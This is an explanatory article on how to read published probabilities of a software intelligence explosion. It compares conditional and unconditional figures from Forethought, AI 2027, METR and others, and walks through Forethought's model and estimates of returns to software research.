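# Conditional and unconditional probabilities of a software intelligence explosion, and how to compare them

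## What does a probability of a software intelligence explosion refer to?

A software intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress that comes from AI systems improving AI software, without any need for more computing hardware. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought uses "software" to mean every source of AI progress except added computing power. This includes algorithms, training data, fine-tuning, scaffolding (the programs around a model that let it use tools or work through long tasks) and techniques that improve a model's answers as it produces them.

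Several groups have estimated the probability of a software intelligence explosion. Their estimates include 8% and about 60%. Much of this variation arises because the groups answered different questions.

### The feedback loop

The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would be far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells out a condition that Good left implicit. The process has to repeat, so each system must be good enough at AI research to build a better successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom later developed Good's argument, while the AI researcher François Chollet replied that diminishing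 returns or more basic constraints would prevent rapid runaway improvement.

Good's argument does not separate software from hardware. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes a loop in which AI writes better software, one in which AI designs better chips, and one in which AI and robots build more chips. Training a new frontier model takes about three months, getting a new chip technology into factories and producing a large stock takes many months, and building new factories takes years. A software explosion could therefore be the most sudden of the three.

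More chips and better software can both produce a better model. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Forethought's Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson note that GPT-3 was essentially GPT-2 with far more computing power. Software progress gets more out of existing chips. Eth and Davidson cite an OpenAI finding that the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

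*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in two halves. Better AI enlarges the research workforce, because the systems do more of the work and do it faster. That workforce produces better AI, which enlarges the workforce again. Twice as many copies of a model can run on the same chips if it needs half the computing power, and each copy of a more capable model does better work.

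People still do part of the work of AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that by August 2026 its AI systems were completing 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision. AI research is fully automated when AI systems can do all the work of human AI researchers. Forethought calls such systems ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation", and many of the published probabilities are for what happens after they arrive.

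Reaching that point would not guarantee an explosion. Chan and colleagues list four sources of friction: discoveries get harder to make, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and some processes, such as long training runs, take time however many researchers are available.

### Returns to software research

The returns to software research, or r, measure the balance between a growing workforce and harder discoveries. Forethought explains this with an example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen. Two researchers need three months to write the six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write the eighteen. Each doubling takes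 longer than the last, so progress keeps slowing.

Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, which two researchers finish in a month and a half. If the number of papers per doubling keeps growing by half each time, every doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Discoveries are still getting harder, but the workforce is growing faster than the difficulty.

The value of r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the fizzling case, the total number of papers roughly triples with each software doubling, so r is about 0.6. In the accelerating case, r is about 1.7. After full automation, progress speeds up if r is above 1, slows if r is below 1, and continues at a steady exponential rate if r is exactly 1. r cannot stay above 1 forever, because software must eventually approach physical and computational limits.

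Ord's paper and Forethought's both use the letter r, with a threshold of 1, but they define it differently. In Ord's paper, r is the power to which the level of AI is raised in an equation for its growth, so a value of 1.3 there does not mean the same as 1.3 in Forethought's.

The stock of chips in the example never changes. This assumption, called fixed compute, means that the computing power used for AI research stops growing, so any further progress must come from software. Researchers compare progress from hardware and software using effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives a simple case in which a new model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, so effective compute rises fourfold. Forethought estimates that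 the effective compute behind AI development has recently grown about tenfold a year.

### Conditional and unconditional probability

A traveller has to change trains tomorrow morning. She has a 60% chance of missing the second train if the first is late, and a 5% chance if the first is on time. These are conditional probabilities, because each gives the chance of an event assuming that something else is true. The first train is late on one morning in five, so her unconditional probability of missing the second, which doesn't assume that the first is late or on time, is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.16, or 16%.

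The calculation is an instance of the law of total probability. With E for the event and A for the assumption, it reads:

P(E) = P(E given A) × P(A) + P(E given not A) × P(not A)

The unconditional probability always lies between the two conditional ones, and the more likely A is, the closer it is to the probability conditional on A. The traveller's 60% and 16% are both correct for the same morning.

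For a software intelligence explosion, A is usually full automation of AI research. An unconditional forecast also needs a date, because the probability of full automation depends on how much time is allowed. The last term of the formula is zero if the explosion is defined as something that full automation sets off, but anyone who thinks partial automation might be enough has to estimate it.

### Five choices behind every figure

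The meaning of a published figure depends on what its authors assume has already happened, whether they hold computing power fixed, what they count as an explosion, what date or time window they set, and what kind of number they report.

Forethought assumes full automation and also that nobody pauses the work to understand it, make it safe or assess legal risk. By contrast, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) does not require full automation. In its model, AI takes over a growing share of research tasks but never all of them, and an explosion can still occur if that share and the efficiency of AI both rise fast enough.

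Both these models hold computing power fixed, and Tadepalli also holds the number of human researchers fixed. Real developers will probably keep adding chips, as Forethought acknowledges. Forecasts about the real world usually allow for this, so it matters whether the extra chips count towards the result. They did count in a pilot survey that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. The question was about total effective compute, so a large enough hardware build-out could have met the threshold without a software explosion.

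There is no agreed definition of a software intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues mean years of advances within months or less, but acknowledge that a precise definition still has to be worked out. Davidson and colleagues call any threshold fairly arbitrary and set none. Chan and colleagues also require self-sustaining acceleration, whereas Davidson and colleagues would accept a single large jump in speed when AI replaces human researchers, even if the pace rose no further. Other forecasters use a level of ability as their outcome. For example, AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* gives a median date of April 2028 for AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, with a range from June 2027 to after 2100.

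A description of a software intelligence explosion can include a duration or a deadline, which are easy to confuse. "Three years of progress within one year" sets a duration, and that year could fall in 2028 or 2045, whereas "before 2029" sets a deadline. Tadepalli's definition has neither, because it concerns whether growth keeps accelerating in the long run.

The last choice is whether the probability is a share of model runs or a credence. Forethought and Tadepalli drew input values at random from ranges they considered plausible, ran their models many times and counted the runs that ended in an explosion. The share of such runs reflects uncertainty about the inputs but not the chance that the model is wrong, and Forethought puts little faith in its exact figures. A credence is a person's degree of belief and can include doubts that the model leaves out.

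Survey results need the same care because a headline could report the share of respondents who think the event more likely than not, the median answer or the average answer. If six of ten respondents put the probability at 55% and the other four put it at 5%, the share is 60%, the median is 55% and the average is 35%.

Four published figures show how far the choices can differ:

| Figure | Assumed to have happened | Computing power | What counts | Time | Kind of number |
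|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought: about 60% | Full automation, no human bottlenecks | Fixed | At least 3 years of AI progress within 1 year | No calendar date; the clock starts at full automation | Share of model runs |
| Tadepalli: 49% | No full automation required | Fixed, as is human labour | Self-sustaining acceleration | None | Share of model runs |
| Davidson and colleagues: about 50% | Automated software research, no human bottlenecks | No contribution from better or more chips | Each advance in capability comes sooner than the last | None | Authors' credence |
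| METR pilot survey: 20% and 8% | Nothing | Free to grow, and counted | Six years' growth in effective compute within two years | Before 2029 | Medians of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters |

Superforecasters are people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments or on public forecasting platforms. The six years in the survey question ran from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, so the respondents were judging a threefold acceleration. Forethought's threshold is also roughly threefold, so its 60% seems to directly contradict the superforecasters' 8%.

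Estimates of 60%, 20% and 8% can all be consistent with the same view of what full automation would lead to. If full automation comes early enough to affect the result before 2029, assume the chance of a threefold acceleration is 60%, and if it does not, 2%. Both inputs are illustrative, and the first ignores the differences in definition. Someone who gives such early automation a 10% chance then arrives at 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9, or about 8%. Someone who gives it a 31% chance arrives at 20%, the experts' median.

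The survey provides some evidence on whether the respondents actually shared that view. METR also asked them to suppose that a panel of experts had agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Under that assumption, the expert group thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. Doubt about when automation will happen therefore cannot fully explain a low figure from those superforecasters, because they also doubt that so large an acceleration would follow.

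## What does a figure that assumes full automation tell us?

Forethought estimates a chance of about 60% (57% before rounding) that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year after AI takes over all AI research. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden built the model behind this estimate for Forethought and published its equations, inputs and code. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

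### The equations

The model tracks one quantity, S, the level of AI software. Software doubles when an improvement helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the same system would. The model therefore treats a more capable system as equivalent to more copies of a less capable one. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later model from the group behind AI 2027, instead tracks "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions and selecting and interpreting experiments. The group considers this a more natural unit than a count of parallel workers.

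With some constants merged into one, Forethought's equation for the growth of software is:

dS/dt = a × (L^α × C^(1 − α))^λ × S^(1 − β)

L is the cognitive labour used in research, C is the computing power available for experiments, and a sets the starting pace. The exponent α is the weight of labour relative to computing power. λ is below 1 because researchers who work in parallel make each other less productive, and β measures how much harder improvements become as software gets better.

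After full automation AI does the research, so L rises in proportion to S, while C stays constant. The growth rate of software is then proportional to S^(λα − β), and each doubling takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the one before. Davidson and Houlden define p as λα and r as λα/β, which turns the rule into:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and the doublings get shorter. How quickly they shorten also depends on the other parameter, p, which is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the amount of parallel labour doubles. In the earlier example of researchers writing papers, two researchers wrote twice as many papers as one, so p was 1. With r at 1.7, each doubling took 75% as long as the last. With the same r but a p of 0.3, as in Forethought's central case, each doubling would take 92% as long as the last.

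Under this rule, any r above 1 would take software to infinity in a finite time. To prevent that, the model subtracts a fixed amount from r after every doubling, so that r reaches zero at the effective limit. A run can therefore accelerate at first and slow down later.

### From four inputs to 57%

The user of the model has to supply four inputs. Davidson and Houlden chose these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
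|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the effective limit, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A program draws the inputs for each run at random from these ranges, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. For the distance to the limit, every value in the range is equally likely. The other three inputs are drawn uniformly on a logarithmic scale, so an initial speed-up between 2 and 8 is as likely as one between 8 and 32.

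The program also has to convert software doublings into years of AI progress. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, and that software and added computing power have each supplied half of all AI progress. A year's worth of progress from software alone then takes eight doublings, and three years' worth takes 24. The three-month figure is a judgement. They started from an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the efficiency of training doubles every eight or nine months. They shortened this to six months to include improvements made after the main training run, and then to three because more efficient training also produces more capable systems.

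With an initial speed-up of 8, the first doubling after full automation takes about 11 days. The next table gives the results of applying the rule to five combinations of inputs, with p at 0.3 and the limit 11 years away:

| Initial speed-up | r at the start | Time needed for three years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 | About 7 months |
| 2 | 1.2 | About 29 months |
| 32 | 1.2 | Under 2 months |
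| 8 | 3.6 | Under 3 months |
| 8 | 0.4 | More than a year; the first 12 months bring only about one year of progress |

The central run passes the test comfortably, although its acceleration is mild. Progress speeds up for 15 doublings, until it is a third faster than at the start, and then begins to slow. Most of the compression comes from the initial speed-up. Only 57% of runs succeed, because a low speed-up or a low r is enough to make a run fail, and each has a substantial chance of occurring under the ranges used.

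The program draws r and p independently even though both contain λα. Davidson and Houlden draw r directly, instead of calculating it from the more basic quantities λα and β, because they think the best available evidence is about r itself. That evidence comes from comparing the growth of research effort with the growth of software. If it suggests that r is 2, a high value of λα is a reason to think β is high too. They doubt that a more sophisticated procedure would change the result much.

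### Estimating the initial speed-up

Nobody has observed a fully automated AI laboratory, so estimates of the initial speed-up rest on surveys and simple models. In one survey, five current or former employees of frontier AI companies were asked to imagine 30 AI copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. Their estimates of how much this would speed up overall AI progress had a geometric mean of about 5. Davidson and Houlden doubled this to 10 for software progress, since software accounts for half of overall progress. According to AI 2027, respondents were also told that computing power would keep growing at its usual rate, whereas Forethought's model holds it constant. When the same five people estimated the separate sources of the speed-up, such as catching bugs before an experiment runs, their combined answers implied a factor of 28.

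Another estimate starts from how much researchers depend on computing power. AI 2027 reports an informal poll in which six AI safety researchers said how fast they would work with a tenth of their present computing power. The median answer was 60% of the current pace. AI 2027 lowers this to 40%, on the guess that frontier research depends more heavily on computing power, and uses 22% for a thirtieth of the computing power. A researcher who works 30 times as fast has a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of thought, which gives a speed-up of 30 × 0.22, or about 7. A further guess is that having 30 copies of each researcher would multiply this by 3, for a total of 21. With the poll's 60%, the same method would give roughly twice as much. The 40% in this calculation is the pace that remains, although Forethought describes it as the size of the slowdown.

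Davidson and Houlden also applied their equation. With α at 0.5 and λ at 0.6, thinking 30 times as fast multiplies the pace by 30^0.5, or 5.5, and having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by 30^0.3, or 2.8. Together they multiply it by 15. Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence for the value of λ.

These estimates of 10, 15, 21 and 28 are all above the median of 8 that the model uses. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower value because weaker AI systems would probably have sped up research and found many of the easier improvements before full automation. The choice matters because doubling the initial speed-up makes the whole run twice as fast.

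### Estimating the distance to the effective limit

To estimate how far software could improve, Davidson and Houlden compare the training of an AI system with human learning. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations in 30 years of learning, and suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28. Software could then improve about 10,000-fold, or four tenfold steps, before matching the efficiency of human learning. They allow for two to six steps.

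Human learning is not the limit either. A brain may receive far too little data for its size, much of what people learn has nothing to do with AI research, and better teaching material could help. An artificial system would also be free of some biological constraints. The paper's ranges for these gains are guesses, and the high ends multiply to 14 tenfold steps. The paper reduces this to 10 because some gains may overlap and the total seemed extremely high. The low ends give four steps. Adding the two parts gives 6 to 16 steps. Each step counts as a year of progress because effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year.

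The authors call this input a massive uncertainty, and little in the argument rules out a much higher limit. The limit affects the 57% less than that uncertainty might suggest, because three years of progress is well short of even the lowest limit. When the limit is only six years of progress away, the central run still makes three years of progress in under ten months.

### What else the 57% assumes

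Besides full automation, Davidson and Houlden assume that there are no pauses, that computing power stays fixed, and that each doubling of effective compute keeps improving AI by as much as it has in recent years. Future doublings could improve AI less if developers have to spend a lot of computing power on producing good training data, which they did not need to do in the past. They could also improve it more if developers find methods that make better use of effective compute than today's. The model also leaves out any radical change of method and any sudden end to progress, so Davidson and Houlden expect it to understate the chance of extreme results in both directions.

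A reader can assign a probability to some of these assumptions. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer would hold back its automated researchers long enough to prevent an explosion, and a 57% chance of an explosion otherwise. The overall chance of an explosion is then 0.57 × 0.7, or about 40%. A pause of a few months would lower the chance less, because three years of progress could still fit into the year after it ended. Constant computing power is different, because Davidson and Houlden do not expect it to happen and assume it only to isolate what software could do alone.

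The main model also ignores the time it takes to retrain AI systems. Developers have to retrain their systems to benefit from many improvements, so long training runs would slow a fast explosion. In a variant of the model, the length of a training run halves whenever the pace of progress doubles, and some software improvements are used to shorten training runs. This weakens both the acceleration and the later slowdown, when training runs can get longer again. The variant gives 57%, against 56% for a matching set of model runs without this change.

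### Where full automation begins

Full automation could add very little or a great deal to a company's research labour. Replacing each researcher with one slightly better AI system would hardly change the amount, while replacing each with a million much better systems would increase it enormously. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that automation also comes in degrees, from using AI to suggest hypotheses to having teams of artificial researchers carry out every stage of the work.

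Forethought sets its threshold at AI that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, which amounts to 900 times as much cognitive labour. AI 2027 uses the same number of copies and the same speed for two milestones that cover different kinds of work. Its "superhuman coder" matches the company's best programmer at coding tasks, while people still decide which experiments to run. Its "superhuman AI researcher" matches the best human researcher at the whole job.

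| Threshold | What AI can do | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027's superhuman coder | All the coding in AI research, as well as the best human coder | 5 |
| Forethought's ASARA | All AI research, as well as the researchers it replaces | 8 |
| AI 2027's superhuman AI researcher | All AI research, as well as the best human researcher | 25 |

According to AI 2027, the superhuman coder does its own work perhaps 100 times as fast as people do, but research speeds up only by a factor of 5 overall because it still has to wait for experiments to run and for people to interpret them. For the superhuman AI researcher, Forethought quotes a factor of 417, which comes from multiplying guesses about separate benefits. AI 2027 says that 417 felt too high and prefers two other methods, which gave 26 and 24. It settles on 25.

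Those two methods draw on the survey of five employees and the poll about computing power that Forethought also used, so the two groups' figures are not independent evidence. AI 2027 added a factor of about 2.5 for replacing a mixed workforce with copies of its best member. Multiplying Forethought's 8 by 2.5 gives 20, close to AI 2027's 25. Most of the apparent disagreement about the speed-up therefore comes from how each group defines the threshold.

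A stricter threshold also means that more of the progress happens before the condition is met. AI 2027 estimates that human researchers would most likely need about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher without AI's help. Forecasters count that progress as part of the explosion if they condition on the superhuman coder, but assume it has already happened if they condition on the superhuman AI researcher.

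In the central run of Forethought's model, the first three years of progress after Forethought's threshold for full automation take about seven months. Suppose another forecaster reserves the term "full automation" for the more capable systems that exist at the end of those seven months. By then r has fallen from 1.2 to about 0.9, and the next three years of progress take about 19 months. This forecaster would say that no explosion followed full automation, while Forethought would say that one did, although both are describing the same events.

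Correcting for a stricter threshold means lowering r and the distance to the limit as well as raising the initial speed-up, because the more capable systems would work faster but reaching them would have used up some of the available improvements. Davidson and Houlden were aware of this problem when choosing their threshold. With a very weak definition, the model would start with a slow explosion and leave out the boost from growing computing power over the following years, while with a very strong one, much of the explosion would be over before the model started.

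They also built a "gradual boost" variant, in which AI increasingly speeds up software progress on the way from today's systems to full automation. The variant starts earlier, when more improvements remain to be found, so they raised r and the distance to the limit. It gives 59%, almost the same as the main model. This similarity suggests that their allowance for earlier progress was about right on their own assumptions. It does not show that the choice of threshold is unimportant, because they changed the inputs along with the starting point.

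### Whether the date of automation matters

Although Forethought's 57% has no date attached, it is best read as an estimate for automation in about 2030, because of two of its inputs. Davidson and Houlden lowered their estimate of r by 0.5 to allow for the software progress they expected by 2030. They also used a figure of 10^28 operations for training the first automated researcher, which is a tenth of what Epoch AI thinks the largest developer could manage by the end of the decade.

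If automation came later, software might have less room to improve. The 0.5 reduction in r corresponds to three tenfold gains in efficiency. Three more such gains before automation would lower r from 1.2 to about 0.7. The authors assume one tenfold gain every two years, so this would take until about 2036. With r starting at about 0.7 and an initial speed-up of 8, three years of progress would take more than two and a half years in the model.

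An early date could also be a sign that AI research is easier to automate than expected, in which case later progress might be easier too. The AI Futures Project finds this pattern in its simulations. In 17% of all runs, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less than about 70% as long as the one before, an acceleration at least as strong as in AI 2027's central case. The share is 35% among runs in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027. Both percentages leave out the effects of added computing power and better coding. The pattern results partly from the modellers' assumption that fast improvement in coding tends to go with fast improvement in research taste.

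Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind both AI 2027 and the newer model, is not sure the pattern is right. He suspects that a late explosion could be extremely fast, because vast computing power would have accumulated by then and the first systems to cross the threshold would use it inefficiently. Forethought's reasoning about limits gives this some support. If the first automated researcher took 10^30 operations to train instead of 10^28, its software would be a million times less efficient than human learning instead of 10,000 times, which would leave more to gain. But this depends on why automation came late. If developers had spent the extra years improving software, there would be less left to find, but if they had mainly been adding chips, there could be more.

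Turning a conditional figure into a dated forecast requires knowing whether early or late automation is more likely to lead to an explosion. Suppose automation is certain to arrive eventually and has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. Suppose also that an explosion has a 70% chance of following automation that arrives by then and a 44% chance of following later automation. The average is 57%, but the chance that automation arrives by 2030 and leads to an explosion is 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%. Multiplying the 57% average by 0.5 would give about 29%. If the 70% and 44% were swapped, the correct answer would be 22%.

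## How likely is it that returns exceed one?

After full automation, software progress accelerates only if the returns to software research, r, are above 1. Forethought estimates the chance of this at about 60%, close to its 57% estimate for three years of progress within one year, but either can happen without the other. In Forethought's model, an initial speed-up of 32 produces three years of progress in less than seven months even if r is 0.8. With an initial speed-up of 2, the same progress can take more than a year even if r is 1.2.

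### Estimating r from the past

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates any AI research, because people have been improving AI software for years. Suppose the efficiency of some kind of AI doubles every 9 months while the number of people working on it doubles every 12. Each doubling of people then brings 12/9 doublings of efficiency, so r is about 1.3.

The method rests on a simpler form of the equation behind Forethought's model, which is standard in the economics of innovation. The growth rate of software is proportional to E^λ / A^β, where A is the level of software, E is research labour and β means the same as before. Because E counts only labour, λ here does the work of λα in Forethought's equation. If software grows at a steady rate, the growth of labour must offset the growing difficulty of research, so λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of software.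 This gives:

r = λ/β = growth rate of software ÷ growth rate of research labour

In March 2025, Forethought's Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected estimates for several fields:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of training data needed) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability, a type of logic problem | 3.5 |
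| Linear programming, a type of optimisation problem | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The first five figures come from Epoch AI. Eth and Davidson give most weight to the one for image recognition, for which Epoch AI's 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. They calculated the last figure themselves. The median class of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year on problems with large datasets, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. They warn readers not to rely on this result.

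These estimates leave out some of the ways AI software improves. Eth and Davidson think that improvements made after the main training run, together with faster thinking, could raise r by up to a factor of two, and that gains in capability could raise it by a similar factor. This takes their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because computing power would stop growing. In the main text, they call an explosion "at least decently likely" if hardware stays constant and people do not prevent it.

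Converting their range of 0.5 to 2 into a probability requires an assumption about how likely each value is. If every value in the range is equally likely, r has a 67% chance of being above 1. If values are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the chance is 50%.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), an article for Epoch AI, gives estimates of r for three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that the central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The third interval lies wholly above 1, so if it leaves out 5% at each end, r is at least 95% likely to exceed 1 in that subfield. The other two intervals include 1, so the chance again depends on the shape of the distribution. For the interval from 0.38 to 2.71, a bell curve on an ordinary scale gives about a 78% chance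 that r exceeds 1, while a bell curve on a logarithmic scale gives about 51%.

Even if r is above 1, the acceleration could be fast or slow. Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's central values across the three subfields, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. They calculated that if these values held after full automation, each doubling of software would take 76% as long as the one before. With an initial doubling time of four and a half months, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

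That result depends heavily on λ. A value of 1.40 means doubling the workforce makes research 2.6 times as fast. Under Forethought's central assumption, a p of 0.3, doubling the workforce makes research only 1.2 times as fast. If r is about 1.4 in both cases, Forethought's assumption implies that each software doubling takes 94% as long as the last. Progress then needs about 40 doublings to become ten times as fast, compared with eight or nine in Chan and colleagues' calculation.

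### How Forethought gets from 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition and adjust it five times. The model's range for r runs from a third of the final median to three times it. With the same logarithmic spread around any median m between 1/3 and 3, the chance that r is above 1 is:

P(r > 1) = 1/2 + ln(m) / (2 × ln 3)

With a median of 1.2, this is 0.5 + 0.182/2.197, or about 58%, which Forethought rounds to 60%. The other percentages in this table show what the same spread would give at each earlier step:

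| Step | Median r | Chance that r is above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start with training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 | 65% |
| Add the value of more capable systems (× 2) | 2.8 | 97% |
| Add improvements made after the main training run (× 1.45) | 4 | 100% |
| Stop the growth of computing power for experiments | 3 | 100% |
| Keep hardware at one scale (× 9/16) | 1.7 | 74% |
| Allow for worsening returns by 2030 (− 0.5) | 1.2 | 58% |

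The first adjustment is for capability. Epoch AI's figure concerns the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard, but a developer can also use an efficiency gain to train a better system with the same computing power. Davidson and Houlden therefore ask how many extra copies of the old system would be as useful as the better one. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that doubling the effective compute used in training is as useful as doubling the number of copies about 1.7 times. Studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5 times, and Davidson and Houlden use a value of 2.

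The estimate of r rises again because fine-tuning, scaffolding and better prompts improve AI after its main training run, and some of them also let it think faster. The increase is less than half, because such techniques may soon stop helping if the underlying model stays the same.

Davidson and Houlden reduce the figure from 4 to 3 by judgement, because growing computing power has let researchers run more and more experiments of a given size, and this would stop if the stock of chips stopped growing. They keep the reduction modest because they think the most informative experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so the number of experiments researchers can run at that size has never grown much.

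Larger computers have also let researchers discover algorithms that work only at very large scales. Such algorithms are easy to find when nobody has worked at those scales before, but with a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have no new scales to explore. To estimate the size of this effect, Davidson and Houlden use OpenAI's image-recognition study, which held the standard of performance fixed. The study's 44-fold gain means that efficiency doubled every 16 months. In Epoch AI's analysis it doubled every 9 months, so Davidson and Houlden multiply r by 9/16.

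The last reduction lowers r by 0.5 to allow for software progress by 2030. Returns diminish faster in most fields than in software, and Davidson and Houlden expect software to become more like other fields over time. They spread the fall of r to zero over ten tenfold improvements, but ten is close to their estimate of how many remain after full automation. In the "gradual boost" variant, which starts from today's AI, the median estimate is 14. Spreading the decline over 14 tenfold improvements would leave r at about 1.3, with a 63% chance that it exceeds 1.

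The increases multiply r by almost three, and the reductions then remove about 70% of it, so the final median is near the starting figure. Someone who accepted only the increases would be certain that r exceeds 1, while accepting only the reductions, with the last treated as a 30% cut, would give a median of about 0.4 and a 10% chance that r exceeds 1. The 58% therefore depends more on the adjustments than on the image recognition data.

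Even smaller disagreements about the value of capability gains matter. Using 1.7 would lower the final probability to 51%, and using 2.5 would raise it to 68%. The width of the range around the median matters much less. With the median at 1.2, a range of twofold either way gives a probability of 63%, and a range of fivefold either way gives 56%.

### Problems with the underlying data

The size of an automated workforce depends on how much computing power it takes to run a trained system. Chan and colleagues point out that existing estimates of r measure the efficiency of training instead, and nobody knows whether research effort improves the two at similar rates.

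Davidson and Houlden test how much this matters by leaving out capability gains and counting only reductions in the compute needed to run AI. They reason that a fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts that compute by a factor of only two to four, so r falls from 1.4 to about 1. Techniques that reduce the compute a finished model needs, such as removing unneeded parameters, raise r back to between 1 and 2. They conclude that r is still fairly likely to exceed 1. However, this check omits the three reductions for fixed computing power and worsening returns that they apply in their main estimate. Applying these in the same proportions would lower the range to between 0.3 and 0.6, so the case for r above 1 depends heavily on the value of capability gains.

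Computing power also grew throughout the period the data cover, so some of the progress that researchers attribute to better software may have come from more chips or depended on them. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small gains in little ones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with an extreme case in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In their example, capability is computing power multiplied by algorithmic quality, but quality counts only up to the level of computing power. With computing power at 10, raising quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising it again to 20 adds nothing until there are more chips. A value of r measured while computing power and quality were both growing would be too high for a world with fixed computing power. Forethought's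 reductions are meant to correct for this, but nobody knows how large the correction should be.

Research labour is hard to count as well. Ho and Whitfill use the number of distinct authors who have published papers in a field, as Chan and colleagues explain. A narrow definition of the field misses people elsewhere whose ideas contributed to its progress, while a broad one includes people who contributed nothing. This biases r if the number of authors counted grows at a different rate from the number of actual contributors. If efficiency doubles every 9 months and the number of authors counted doubles every 12, r appears to be 1.3. But if the number of actual contributors doubles every 8 months, r is only 0.9.

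Other weaknesses could make estimates of r too low. Most estimates cover only the main training run, and they may undervalue capability if a huge number of mediocre researchers cannot replace one genius. It is also uncertain whether the equation holds at high speeds. According to Chan and colleagues, economists have tested such models on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in an explosion. Ho and Whitfill call the debate's data and assumptions "shakier than most people realize" and argue that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence.

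### Why acceleration may be impossible now but possible later

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more people or chips. Their condition does not require full automation:

returns to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Across existing models, multiplying training compute by e, or about 2.7, is associated with a rise of roughly 6.5 points, so each doubling corresponds to about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the score by the same amount. They set the returns to research at 1 because available estimates suggest that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year.

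With returns of 1, the pace of progress holds steady only if doubling algorithmic efficiency also doubles research effort. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, so each point must add ln 2 / 4.5, or about 0.15, to the natural logarithm of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues give this threshold as 15% per point, which is equivalent to compound growth of nearly 17% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the current figure by comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with the coding agent Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain, or about 9% per point. Meeting the threshold would have taken a nearly twelvefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think that even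 fourfold is very likely an overestimate. They also note that research productivity rises by less than engineers' productivity, because research needs more than labour.

However, the 9% is an average, and they think the effect of each point has been growing. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the average would still be 9%. But each of the last four points would have added about 17% on the logarithmic scale, which is above the threshold.

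The threshold also depends on the returns to research. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled, returns would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below their 9%. But effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would lower the estimated returns and raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

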